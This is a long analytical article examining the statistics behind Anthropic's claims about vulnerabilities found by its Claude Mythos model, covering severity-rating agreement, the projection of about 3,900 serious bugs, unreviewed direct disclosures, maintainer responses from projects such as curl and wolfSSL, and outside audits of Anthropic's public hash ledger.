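In the launch post of 7 April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software. People had checked only a small part of these, so most of the severity ratings were the model's own. To support these ratings, the researchers reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. The contractors' ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports (about 176) and were within one level in 98% (about 194). The researchers said they could not be certain about the unreviewed vulnerabilities, but if the pattern held, they expected to have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more rated high.

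*Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, objected mainly that Anthropic had extrapolated its thousands of severe bugs from just 198 manual reviews. The sample size alone is not a serious problem. If the contractors had picked 198 reports at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, whether Anthropic had two thousand reports or twenty thousand.

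But the contractors did not get a random sample. According to the launch post, Anthropic triaged every bug and then sent them the most severe ones. The 198 reports could therefore show how accurate the model's ratings were for the most severe bugs, but not for the rest.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and David Lie objected, like Khlaaf, to the lack of a false positive rate. Their essay, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the 89% "impressive, but incomplete" for that reason. (They also wrote that the contractors had agreed with the model 198 times, but 198 is the number of reports reviewed.)

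The security blog flyingpenguin looked for supporting data in the system card, the technical report Anthropic released with the model. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, its post on the subject, says the card's 244 pages contain no count of unknown vulnerabilities, no breakdown by severity and no distribution of CVSS scores. The claim of thousands of vulnerabilities appeared only in the launch post and the Glasswing announcement. The comparison of 198 reports was therefore the main public evidence in April for how severe the findings were.

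The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the model rated severity accurately, because the scale has only four levels and a one-level drop from high to medium removes a bug from the serious group. If the model had rated every bug high and the contractors had rated every one medium, 100% of the ratings would have been within one level of each other, but none of the bugs would have been confirmed as serious.

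### Why the May result looks worse

If the firms had kept the model's rating for 89% of the 1,587 real bugs in May, about 1,412 would have stayed high or critical rather than 1,094, and the projection would have been about 5,000 rather than 3,900.

Exact agreement in this group was at most 69%, because some of the 1,094 may have moved between critical and high, which the April comparison would have counted as a disagreement. A gap of 20 points or more is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 198.

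The mix of severities could in principle explain the gap between the April and May figures, because agreement on medium and low bugs would have raised the April figure, while the May figure leaves those bugs out. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 198 reports the model had rated critical, high, medium or low. The contractors disagreed with the model on about 22 of the 198. For those 22 to make up 31% of the reports rated high or critical, the model could have given only about 71 reports those ratings. It would have rated the other 127 medium or low, and the contractors would have had to agree with every one of those ratings. Such a large share of medium and low bugs is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it sent the most severe bugs to the contractors.

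More likely, the April reports had already passed a stricter selection. A small research team had chosen the targets and worked mostly on memory bugs, which it knew well. If the team dropped or corrected inflated ratings before sending the reports out, the contractors would have found less to change. The later scan covered more than 1,000 projects, and the team could hardly have given each finding the same attention. The reviewers may also have applied different standards, since Anthropic hasn't said whether the April contractors and the six May firms were the same.

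According to Anthropic, maintainers often have their own rules for rating severity, which the model does not see when it runs. A bug that one project rates critical may be rated low in another. Anthropic says the firms take this context into account, "which is why their assessments tend to be lower."

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, also considers context when it scans its own software. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* says that the foundation orders reports by how soon maintainers should deal with them, given how people actually run the software. It does not rely on the severity label alone, so a high-severity bug in code that nobody reaches can wait.

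Missing context explains why a firm would lower a rating. But firms lowered ratings much more often in May than in April, and missing context would explain that increase only if the later reviewers knew more about the projects or the later projects had more unusual rules.

### The November comparison

A table in the 2 November dashboard compares the model's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings, some of which come from other Claude models.

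| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Anthropic calculates 88.0% exact agreement and 97.9% agreement within one level, almost the same as in April. Readers can also use the table to repeat the May calculation. The model had rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them (96%) in that group and lowered the other 57.

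The firms had lowered the severity ratings of 493 findings by May, so at least 436 of those findings must be missing from the November table, unless the firms later revised their ratings. The table covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious bugs, so a finding that a firm lowers to medium is less likely to enter the ledger and be counted as a disagreement.

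The April sample may have had this flaw too. If Anthropic had already chosen to send those 198 reports to maintainers, that would explain why the April and November percentages are so close. The May figure of 69% would then be the better guide to how accurate the model's serious ratings are, because it covers the reviewed findings whether or not Anthropic reported them.

Priority for serious bugs cannot be the whole explanation, though. The firms rated 457 findings in the November table medium or low, and the model had also rated 400 of those medium or low. By contrast, among the findings reviewed by May, the firms had lowered the ratings of 493, while the model itself had rated only about 139 real ones medium or low. The firms may have reviewed many more of the lower-rated candidates over the summer, or the newer models may have rated severity better. Anthropic has not published enough to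 tell.

The firms agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to high. Including the few findings whose ratings they raised, they rated 189 critical and 1,222 high. If the 3,900 projected vulnerabilities divided in the same ratio, about 520 would be critical. The April forecast of more than a thousand critical bugs also covered closed-source software, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the forecast looks much less well supported than the claim about serious bugs in general.

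### How maintainers rated the same bugs

Maintainers, who know their own software best, rated Anthropic's findings lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the findings in the ledger that both the model and the maintainer had rated. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

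For the share rated serious to fall from 91.5% to 51.3%, the maintainers must have lowered at least 44% of the findings that the model called serious. The true figure is higher if they also raised any, which these overall shares do not show. The firms had lowered 31% in May.

The comparison includes only bugs that maintainers rated, which Anthropic says they typically do in a published advisory. It therefore leaves out most bugs that maintainers dismissed, ignored or fixed without notice. Maintainers are more likely to publish an advisory for a bug they take seriously, so their ratings of all the findings might be lower than 51.3% suggests. The comparison may also include findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, without a firm's review.

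Garrity does not say how many findings he compared. At the time, the ledger listed 82 CVE identifiers and 77 GitHub advisories, which suggests at most about 160 findings, or fewer if some had both. Even with only 100 findings, sampling error would be about 10 percentage points either way, much less than the 40-point gap.

A few projects may also have had a large effect on the share of bugs rated serious. By November, the dashboard listed 95 public CVE records, including 37 from just three projects, wolfSSL, LibreOffice and FreeRDP. All 12 LibreOffice records were rated medium and all 12 FreeRDP records were rated high or critical, although most of the bugs in both were memory errors. Attackers reach the two programs in different ways, and the people who rated the bugs may have followed different rules.

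Maintainers are not neutral either, because a critical advisory can embarrass a project and force its users to update in a hurry. The firms' ratings are therefore a useful second opinion, even though the firms know less about the code.

Garrity repeated his June complaint that the ledger lacks the CVSS metrics, so outsiders cannot find the cause of the gap. These metrics are the answers to the standard questions behind a CVSS score, such as whether an attacker can exploit the bug over the network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much the attack harms confidentiality or availability. They would show readers where two assessors disagreed. For example, a model's score might be based on a damaged file arriving from the internet, while the maintainer knows that only an administrator can load it.

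The titles of two findings on the November dashboard do include scores, 9.1 for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost and 9.8 for one in the chat program Rocket.Chat. Neither gives the metrics behind its score. Garrity suspects the model made a generic judgement of severity and thinks better instructions from a specialist could make its ratings much more accurate.

In October, Anthropic warned that OSS Scanner reports can overstate severity, according to Help Net Security. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes a further warning that the unreviewed reports may be "incorrect or invalid." Help Net Security's report of the results from the scanner's test on 97 serious findings includes no count of changed severity ratings, so it does not show whether overstatement had become less common since May.

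### Where the 3,900 comes from

Anthropic took the share of reviewed findings that were both real and serious, and applied it to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical:

1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4%

62.4% × 6,202 = 3,873, or "nearly 3,900"

Anthropic says the projection uses its "current post-triage true-positive rates". This could confuse readers, because the 62.4% is the true-positive rate (90.6%) multiplied by the share of real bugs that stayed in the top two severity categories (68.9%).

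The calculation implies the following outcome once reviewers have been through the whole group:

| Outcome of review | Already reviewed | Inferred for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, high or critical | 1,094 | 2,779 | 3,873 |
| Real, medium or low | 493 | 1,252 | 1,745 |
| Not a real bug | 165 | 419 | 584 |
| All | 1,752 | 4,450 | 6,202 |

Reviewers had thus confirmed 28% of the projected 3,873 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic inferred the other 72%.

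If the 1,752 were a random sample of the 6,202, the projection's 95% interval would run from roughly 3,750 to 3,990. An interval calculated this way would contain the true total in about 95 out of 100 such samples. The range here is narrow because the sample is large and the 1,094 confirmed bugs are already known, so only the 4,450 unreviewed findings add uncertainty.

Even for a random sample, this interval is probably a little too narrow. It treats each finding as independent, but findings from one project tend to get similar ratings, judging by the LibreOffice and FreeRDP records. Fifty findings from one project are therefore less informative about the whole group than one each from fifty projects. If the 1,752 findings were only as informative as 438 independent ones, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 3,640 to 4,110.

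### What selection could do to the estimate

The interval does not account for a difference between the reviewed and unreviewed findings, which could affect the total much more than chance. If just under 60% of the unreviewed findings were serious, instead of 62.4%, the total would drop below 3,750. At half the observed rate (31.2%), they would add about 1,390 bugs, for a total of about 2,480. At a quarter of the observed rate, the total would be about 1,790.

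The order of review could produce such a difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model rated 1,200 of the 6,202 findings critical and the rest high. The firms checked all the critical findings first and confirmed 900 as high or critical. They then checked 552 of the findings rated high and confirmed 194, or 35%. These numbers match the published totals of 1,752 reviewed and 1,094 confirmed. But at that 35% rate, the remaining 4,450 findings would add only about 1,560, for a total of about 2,660.

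A reviewer must lower a critical finding by two levels to take it out of the serious group, but a high finding by only one. Starting with the worst findings could therefore raise the observed share even if the model's ratings were equally inaccurate throughout.

Starting with the most convincing findings would also raise it. These might be the ones with a working exploit, which are more likely to be real and easier to rate because the exploit shows what an attacker can do. The unreviewed remainder would then contain more false positives and more bugs with exaggerated consequences. If the firms worked down a list in either order, the findings they checked most recently would be a better guide to the remainder than the average of all the findings they had checked. Anthropic did not publish results by month or batch.

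Some kinds of selection could have the opposite effect. If the firms started with the best-known projects, they may have seen more bugs in code with strong defences, and a defence that blocks an attack is a reason to lower the bug's severity rating. Less well-known projects may have fewer such defences, so more of the model's high ratings there could be correct.

The projection is more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic said it gives priority to serious bugs, and the apparent fall in agreement between April and May is consistent with reviewers having started with the clearest cases. This evidence is only suggestive, and the size of the bias is unknown. The looser claim that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities is safer, because the total would reach 2,000 even if only about 20% of the unreviewed findings proved to be serious, a third of the share observed among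 reviewed findings.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier thought there was something "fishy about the data", though he could not say what. He called it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic could have made the projection easier to check, without exposing any bug, by reporting how many of the 1,752 reviewed findings the model had rated critical and how many high, with the same split for the 4,450 unreviewed findings.

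### Duplicates, upgrades and stricter standards

The projection counts findings, so duplicates would make the number of separate bugs smaller. In the October scanner test, 11 of the 96 real findings were duplicates of known issues or of other findings. If the same share of serious findings in the May group were duplicates, the 3,873 would shrink to about 3,430.

A partial review misses many of the cases where the model reported the same bug twice. A reviewer can check a finding against a project's public bug list at any time, but can recognize two reports of the same bug only after both have come up for review. With 28% of the group reviewed in random order, a reviewed finding that had a copy elsewhere in the group would have only about a 28% chance that the copy had been reviewed too. The share of these duplicates seen by May would therefore be much lower than the share found after a full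 review.

The projection starts from findings that the model rated high or critical, so it leaves out any medium or low finding that a reviewer would upgrade, and including those could raise the total. In the November table, the firms raised 38 of 438 medium or low findings (9%) to high or critical. Those findings were chosen for the ledger, so that share is weak evidence about the 16,817 lower-rated candidates of May, most of which nobody had checked. But if only 5% of those candidates were real and serious, they would add about 840 vulnerabilities.

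Other figures in the May post suggest that the firms had already upgraded some findings. Anthropic counted 530 serious bugs reported to maintainers, about 175 of them direct disclosures, and another 827 confirmed serious bugs that it had not yet reported. Without the direct disclosures, the total is about 1,182, or 88 more than the 1,094 behind the projection. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Upgrades could account for part of it, but to explain all 88, the firms would have had to upgrade nearly two thirds of the roughly 139 real findings that the model had rated medium or low, which seems high. Maintainers' ratings may also have contributed, since Anthropic used them for some of the 530.

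A stricter severity standard would lower the projection. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers would keep at most 56% of the real bugs in the top two severity categories. If so, and if 90.6% of the 6,202 findings are real, the projection would be at most about 3,150. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different sets of bugs, but it shows that the choice of assessor can change the projection by several hundred, well outside the random-sample interval.

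### Whether later data test the projection

On the May dashboard, Anthropic promised to let readers filter the counts by severity "in the near future", and it has since added the filter. Readers can choose whether to use the model's, the firm's or the maintainer's ratings, and can also filter findings by date of discovery.

The unfiltered totals of 2 November (37,966 candidates, 6,376 reviewed and 6,009 confirmed) do not test the projection, because they combine all severities and include newer findings and those of other Claude models. The rise in the true positive rate to 94.2% does not test it either, because a bug can be real and still lose its high rating. The comparison table covers less than a third of the reviewed findings, and Anthropic did not choose that subset at random. The table shows that the firms had rated at least 1,411 findings high or critical by November, but not all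 of these belong to the group used for the May projection.

A proper test would count how many of the original 6,202 findings the firms have reviewed since 22 May and what share of those they confirmed as high or critical. If the share stayed near 62% as the firms worked through most of the remaining 4,450, the projection would hold. If it fell to about 31%, the final count before removing duplicates would be close to 2,480.

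## What maintainers received, accepted and fixed

Most of the 1,726 confirmed bugs had not reached a maintainer by 22 May, which Anthropic attributed to "capacity limitations". The backlog then grew because reviewers confirmed bugs faster than Anthropic reported them. By 2 November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 bugs, of which 1,862 had gone to maintainers and 4,147 were still waiting.

### Two routes to a maintainer

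Of the 1,596 reports, 1,129 were direct disclosures, which Anthropic sent without review because maintainers had asked for them. The request made some sense, since maintainers know the code and can often judge a report faster than an outsider, and the review queue was long.

Most of the 1,129 direct disclosures concerned minor bugs. The model had rated only 175 of them (16%) as high or critical severity, compared with 27% of all its candidates. About 355 of the 467 reviewed reports (76%) were serious.

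In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that contractors were "manually validating every bug report before we send it out". They said Anthropic might eventually have to relax this rule, and promised to announce any change publicly before making it. Six weeks later, seven in ten reports had gone out without validation. The May post reported this after the fact and did not mention any earlier announcement.

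Anthropic therefore appears to have broken its promise of advance notice, which covered "any changes" to the process. In its defence, the rule was meant to protect maintainers from poor reports, and a maintainer who asks for raw findings has given up that protection. But the public had no other way of knowing that most reports were unreviewed.

On the May dashboard, Anthropic described the unreviewed reports as sent to maintainers "at their request". In November, it dropped that phrase and wrote that direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers ask for it, which implies that some now receive unreviewed reports without asking. In its current disclosure policy, Anthropic says each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, but this was true of only 37% of the reports on the November dashboard.

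Skipping the review probably let many duplicates through. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reported in early October that Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them. The dashboard of 2 November shows 3,225, after Anthropic removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the two figures measure the same thing, over a third of the unreviewed reports dropped out of the count within a month.

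### The serious bugs, sent and unsent

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical bugs, about 355 of them after review. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed bugs of the same severity, more than twice the number it had reported after review.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. Subtracting these figures from the dashboard's totals shows how the less serious bugs fared.

| Severity | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
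|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Medium or low (by subtraction) | 1,066 | 22 | 2% |
| All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |

Maintainers had fixed serious bugs at about seven times the rate of minor ones, perhaps because they dealt with the dangerous bugs first. But 954 of the 1,066 minor reports (89%) were direct disclosures, which had not been reviewed, so the rate for minor bugs may also be low because unreviewed reports take longer to check or are more often wrong. Anthropic did not say how many of the patches were for reviewed reports.

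Subtracting the advisories for serious bugs from the total does not give a reliable count for minor ones. Anthropic counted 88 advisories for the 97 patched bugs and 65 for the 75 serious ones, which would leave 23 advisories for only 22 minor bugs. The likely reason is that the 65 are public advisories, while the 88 may include identifiers that an authority had assigned but not yet published.

### How many reports maintainers answered

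Maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports, or 91%, but that figure includes replies that rejected the report.

Anthropic has not published the number of reports that maintainers accepted, which would be a much better test of the model's findings. A reader could easily mistake the 91% for the share that maintainers agreed with. It is almost the same as the 90.8% of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, but this is a coincidence.

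### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. One was that the 90-day disclosure window had only recently opened for many of the bugs. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the dates of the reports, so outsiders can't tell how many were only a few days old.

Anthropic also wrote that a high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only bugs that have been fixed, so it need not conflict with the timing argument. It would conflict if two weeks were typical of all reports, because maintainers should then have fixed most of the older ones already. For example, a project that received 100 reports a month ago and has fixed 15 of them, each in about two weeks, has an average of two weeks even though the other 85 are still unfixed.

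Most of the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May still had no patch known to Anthropic on 2 November, although the 90 days had passed for all of them by then. Anthropic knew of 629 patches for reports of any date, which would cover only 39% of the 1,596 even if every patch were for one of those reports.

Anthropic's next reason was that it probably missed some patches. Maintainers sometimes fix a bug without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then depends on Claude to find the fix in the project's code. Claude had found nine of the 97 counted patches this way. If the true number were twice as high, Claude would have missed another 97 silent fixes while finding nine. Anthropic may well have undercounted, but probably not by enough to change the overall result.

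The remaining reason was that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Later evidence supports this. The share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all of its key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded". From 26 October, curl asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg was describing reports from everyone, and Anthropic's share of the load is unclear.

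Anthropic compared the open-source fixes with those made by customers of Claude Security, its tool for companies, who had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the companies' vulnerabilities were or who had checked them.

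Maintainers may also have decided that some bugs were not worth fixing. Anthropic did not list this among its reasons, though it acknowledges elsewhere that some bugs it counts as real fall outside a project's threat model. Two thirds of the reports concerned medium- or low-severity bugs, and most of those were unreviewed.

### One bug from discovery to patch

The certificate flaw in the wolfSSL library, CVE-2026-5194, is one of the few findings from the May totals that outsiders can follow almost to the end. Devices use the library to check that they have reached the real server. The server presents a certificate digitally signed by a trusted authority, and the library should reject the certificate if the signature is wrong. Anthropic titled the finding "Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts". ECDSA is a widely used signature method, and the title means that an attacker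 could forge a certificate for any website and wolfSSL would accept it.

wolfSSL's developers had fixed the flaw by 22 May, so it should be one of the 75 serious bugs that Anthropic counted as patched. It also has a public CVE record. Anthropic has not named the reviewer. A patch in wolfSSL's own code doesn't protect anyone until manufacturers add the new version to their products and users install it. That last step could take years because the library is on billions of devices.

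Anthropic reported other flaws to wolfSSL as well. The November dashboard lists 13 CVE records for the library, six of them rated high or critical. All six involve a failure to properly check a signature, certificate or authentication code, which is the kind of flaw that is hardest to confirm by machine. The six records for memory errors are all rated medium or low.

### What Mythos found in curl

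Stenberg gave a much less favourable account on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl is installed in more than 20 billion places. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that arranged access to Mythos for open-source developers, offered him direct access, but after weeks of delay he instead accepted a scan by someone he does not name who already had access.

The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another "just a bug". The other three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions.

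This result does not test the 90.8% rate, because no security firm seems to have reviewed the five findings before curl received them. The method also differed from Anthropic's own scan, in which the agents could run the program as well as read its code. According to the report, a person guided the curl analysis, copies of the model read the files, and the main session checked each finding by rereading the source code. If a firm had reviewed the five findings and agreed with curl's team, it would have confirmed two, the vulnerability and the ordinary bug, under Anthropic's definition.

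Curl was also an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The Mythos report listed about twenty further bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, with "barely any false positives". Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been mainly marketing, but added that the model might do much better on other code.

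The scan missed at least one serious flaw, a memory-safety vulnerability that had been in curl since February 2025. The report stated that the scan had found no vulnerabilities of this kind. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) explains that a malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl used memory it had already released. Whoever reported the flaw had used it to run code on the uploading machine, although an attacker would need to know that machine's exact software and memory layout.

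The curl developers rated the flaw high severity. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg counted only two other high-severity CVEs since 2021. The project brought its next release forward to 14 October to deliver the fix. A month later, in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, a message to his mailing list, Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding and reporting the flaw. He did not say which model Anthropic had used or whether a firm had checked the report.

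### OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and Apache

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was more positive. He told Help Net Security in October that AI reports from about 18 months earlier had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as the ones people send, and sometimes better. He said this included raw model output, so his comment also covers unreviewed reports. He did not say how many reports OpenSSL had received or rejected.

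The dashboard lists at least one of Anthropic's OpenSSL findings, CVE-2026-45447, as critical. The bug is in a function that checks signed messages. If a certain list in a message is empty, the function frees memory that belongs to the calling program, which may then keep using it.

The evidence for the database PostgreSQL is a public record, CVE-2026-6479, rather than a comment from its developers. The flaw is in the exchange before a user logs in, when a client can keep alternating between requests for two types of encryption. If the server supports neither, each refusal makes the same function call itself again, with no limit on how deep the calls go. Anyone who can connect to the server could exploit this without a password, and the likely result is a crash. Anthropic lists the flaw as high severity. The record shows that this finding was real, but one accepted bug is not enough to judge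 how accurate the reports to PostgreSQL were overall.

The Apache Software Foundation also received Mythos scans of two of its projects from people connected with Alpha-Omega. It found the results "specific, well-reasoned, and detailed enough to provide value", and they helped persuade the foundation to start scanning its own software. Anthropic funded that work with a donation, so the foundation is not a disinterested judge. Like Arapov, it gave no error rate.

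### Unreviewed reports as a service

On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which made direct disclosure a permanent service. The company said it did this because human validation was slow. Engadget reported that the service uses Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos.

A project's core maintainers apply by submitting an isolated test environment and a file that describes the project. Anthropic decides each case separately and favours established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. It emails accepted projects a bundle of reports from a first scan, then rescans periodically for new bugs and any it missed. Infobae reported that Anthropic had received 116 applications when it announced the service.

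The usual 90-day deadline does not apply to these reports, since some may be wrong. If Anthropic later validates a finding through its normal review, the 90 days can start when it tells the maintainers. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their verified high- and critical-severity reports and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service.

The curl project joined at the end of October, days after Stenberg had described its maintainers as overloaded. The high-severity flaw had persuaded him that the service could be useful, and he expected that other people with AI tools would find and report the same bugs anyway. On 5 November, curl received an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The model had rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low severity and one medium.

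Stenberg published the team's verdicts on the 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were bugs with no security importance, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, because its recommended change to correct code would have created the vulnerability it described.

On the broad reading of Anthropic's definition, which counts any real bug, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were true positives, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. The match with the May rate is a coincidence. Nobody had reviewed these findings, and the model had rated almost all of them low severity, whereas the firms in May had mostly examined findings rated high or critical. Still, the case shows that about nine in ten findings can be true positives even when very few are vulnerabilities.

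curl had also recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, so it would probably have accepted more of the 45 reports a year earlier. Even so, it judged 80% of them to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received from all sources earlier in 2026. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

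The reports also created a lot of work. Stenberg found them far too long, and although several included a suggested patch, a maintainer usually had to write the fix. Most described problems that no user had ever run into. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

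## Outside audits of Anthropic's public records

Maintainers can judge only the reports sent to their own projects, so anyone checking Anthropic's totals has to use the public advisories and the ledger, which is the list of hashes that Anthropic opened on 22 May. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has audited these records several times since April. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and the attacks that use them, and his posts end with an advertisement for its products. His counts are mostly accurate, but some of his conclusions do not follow from them.

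### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, whose hashes are 512 bits long. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits Anthropic to the document while keeping its contents secret.

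Here the document is Anthropic's record of one finding, stored as a structured text file that includes any severity ratings given so far. Anthropic sorts the fields and removes the spaces between them so that the same details always give the same hash. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file on a page for that finding, called a finding card. A reader can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

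A match proves that the file existed in exactly that form when Anthropic published the hash, so the company can't quietly change the model's original severity rating later. A firm's rating is protected in the same way only if the firm gave it before the hash was published, because Anthropic leaves unknown fields empty.

A matching hash does not prove that the bug is new, serious or even real, since a mistaken report has a hash too. Two entries with different hashes may describe the same bug, because each file has its own identifier and creation time.

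The ledger alone does not prove when Anthropic committed a finding. Anthropic wrote in May that the ledger would allow it to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date", but it warns on the November dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure of a date only if somebody saved a copy of the ledger at the time. Coopersmith's email of 23 May records the number of entries but not the hashes.

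Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) is the card for a high-severity flaw in a data compression library. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainer on 27 March, and a patch came out the same day. The hash is dated 9 April, 13 days after the patch, so it can't prove that Anthropic knew about the bug before the developers fixed it. Anthropic revealed the finding on 17 August, 143 days after the report and eight days past the limit that Carlini and colleagues had set in their launch post.

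The card also lists Trail of Bits as the security firm that triaged and reported the bug. Trail of Bits was presumably one of the six firms that Anthropic engaged.

### June: 27 fixed findings and 88 advisories

Garrity published his first audit of the ledger on 9 June. He found that it listed 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories, and that it had not changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. It also left out CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE that Anthropic had named in its launch report. The November dashboard includes that CVE. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its vulnerabilities, but Garrity found that every vulnerability it described had one.

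The 27 and the 88 do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic names a bug in the ledger only after its disclosure window has closed, usually 45 days after the patch, so a bug could have an advisory number and still not be named there. Anthropic added to the confusion by describing the 88 in two ways. Its chart labeled them "Security advisories published", while its text described them as bugs that had "been assigned" a record, which can happen well before the record is public.

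That explanation worked only until 6 July, when the usual 45 days had passed for all 97 bugs, since maintainers had patched them all by 22 May. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported on 28 July that the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. The policy lets Anthropic extend deadlines, but by late July the gap probably existed mainly because Anthropic had not updated the ledger.

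In the June audit, Garrity also estimated how long Anthropic would take to clear its backlog. He assumed that Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports in about 60 days. At that pace, sending all 23,019 candidates would take 865 days, or 2.4 years. Excluding the reports already sent, the remaining 21,423 would take about 2.2 years. Garrity noted that many candidates might not pass review, which would leave fewer to send. The pace also depends on how many reports Anthropic sends without the review, which was 71% of those sent by May.

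Anthropic has since fallen further behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by about 91 a day, while its total of reports rose by about 21 a day. The rate for reports is lower than Garrity's earlier estimate of 27 a day, partly because Anthropic removed duplicates.

The day before Garrity's audit, Bruce Schneier complained on Schneier on Security that Anthropic was withholding details and just saying "trust us". He also found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the bugs. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched bugs, but describing the 174 findings that reviewers rejected would have been much less risky, since most of them presumably were not bugs.

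Schneier also wrote that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not say this without data that Anthropic had not released. The objection is fair, because the missing details make Anthropic's claims hard to disprove as well as to confirm.

flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) objected that Anthropic had published no steps for reproducing the bugs with its launch post, system card or May update. The finding cards partly answer this, because the file behind each hash has a field for those steps. However, the file contains only a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept, so a reader who wants to trigger the bug may have to rebuild the input.

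### September: 202 fixed findings and 421 patches

By the time of Garrity's next audit, on 8 September, Anthropic had updated the ledger. It had 2,736 entries, about a tenth of the 26,153 candidates then on the dashboard:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

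The dashboard, however, gave 421 patched findings and 462 advisories. Anthropic's lists of advisories did not match one another either. Garrity counted 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub advisories in the main ledger, but 70 and 49 in the separate lists. He suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that people had not checked it enough.

Some of the mismatches may arise simply because advisories and findings do not correspond one to one. On the November dashboard, three GitHub advisories for FreeRDP each cover the same three findings, and one of those findings has two CVE numbers. Anthropic also counts identifiers before their records are public. In November, it reported 733 identifiers but listed only about 160 of them, so outsiders could look up roughly one in five.

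Garrity also found 18 bugs whose patches came out before Anthropic reported them. He had seen several such cases in June, including one in Temporal, a program for managing automated workflows. If all 18 were among the 202 fixed findings, they made up 9% of that total. The bugs were real, but the developers had fixed them without Anthropic's report, perhaps because another researcher had found them first. Garrity expected more such cases as findings waited longer in the queue.

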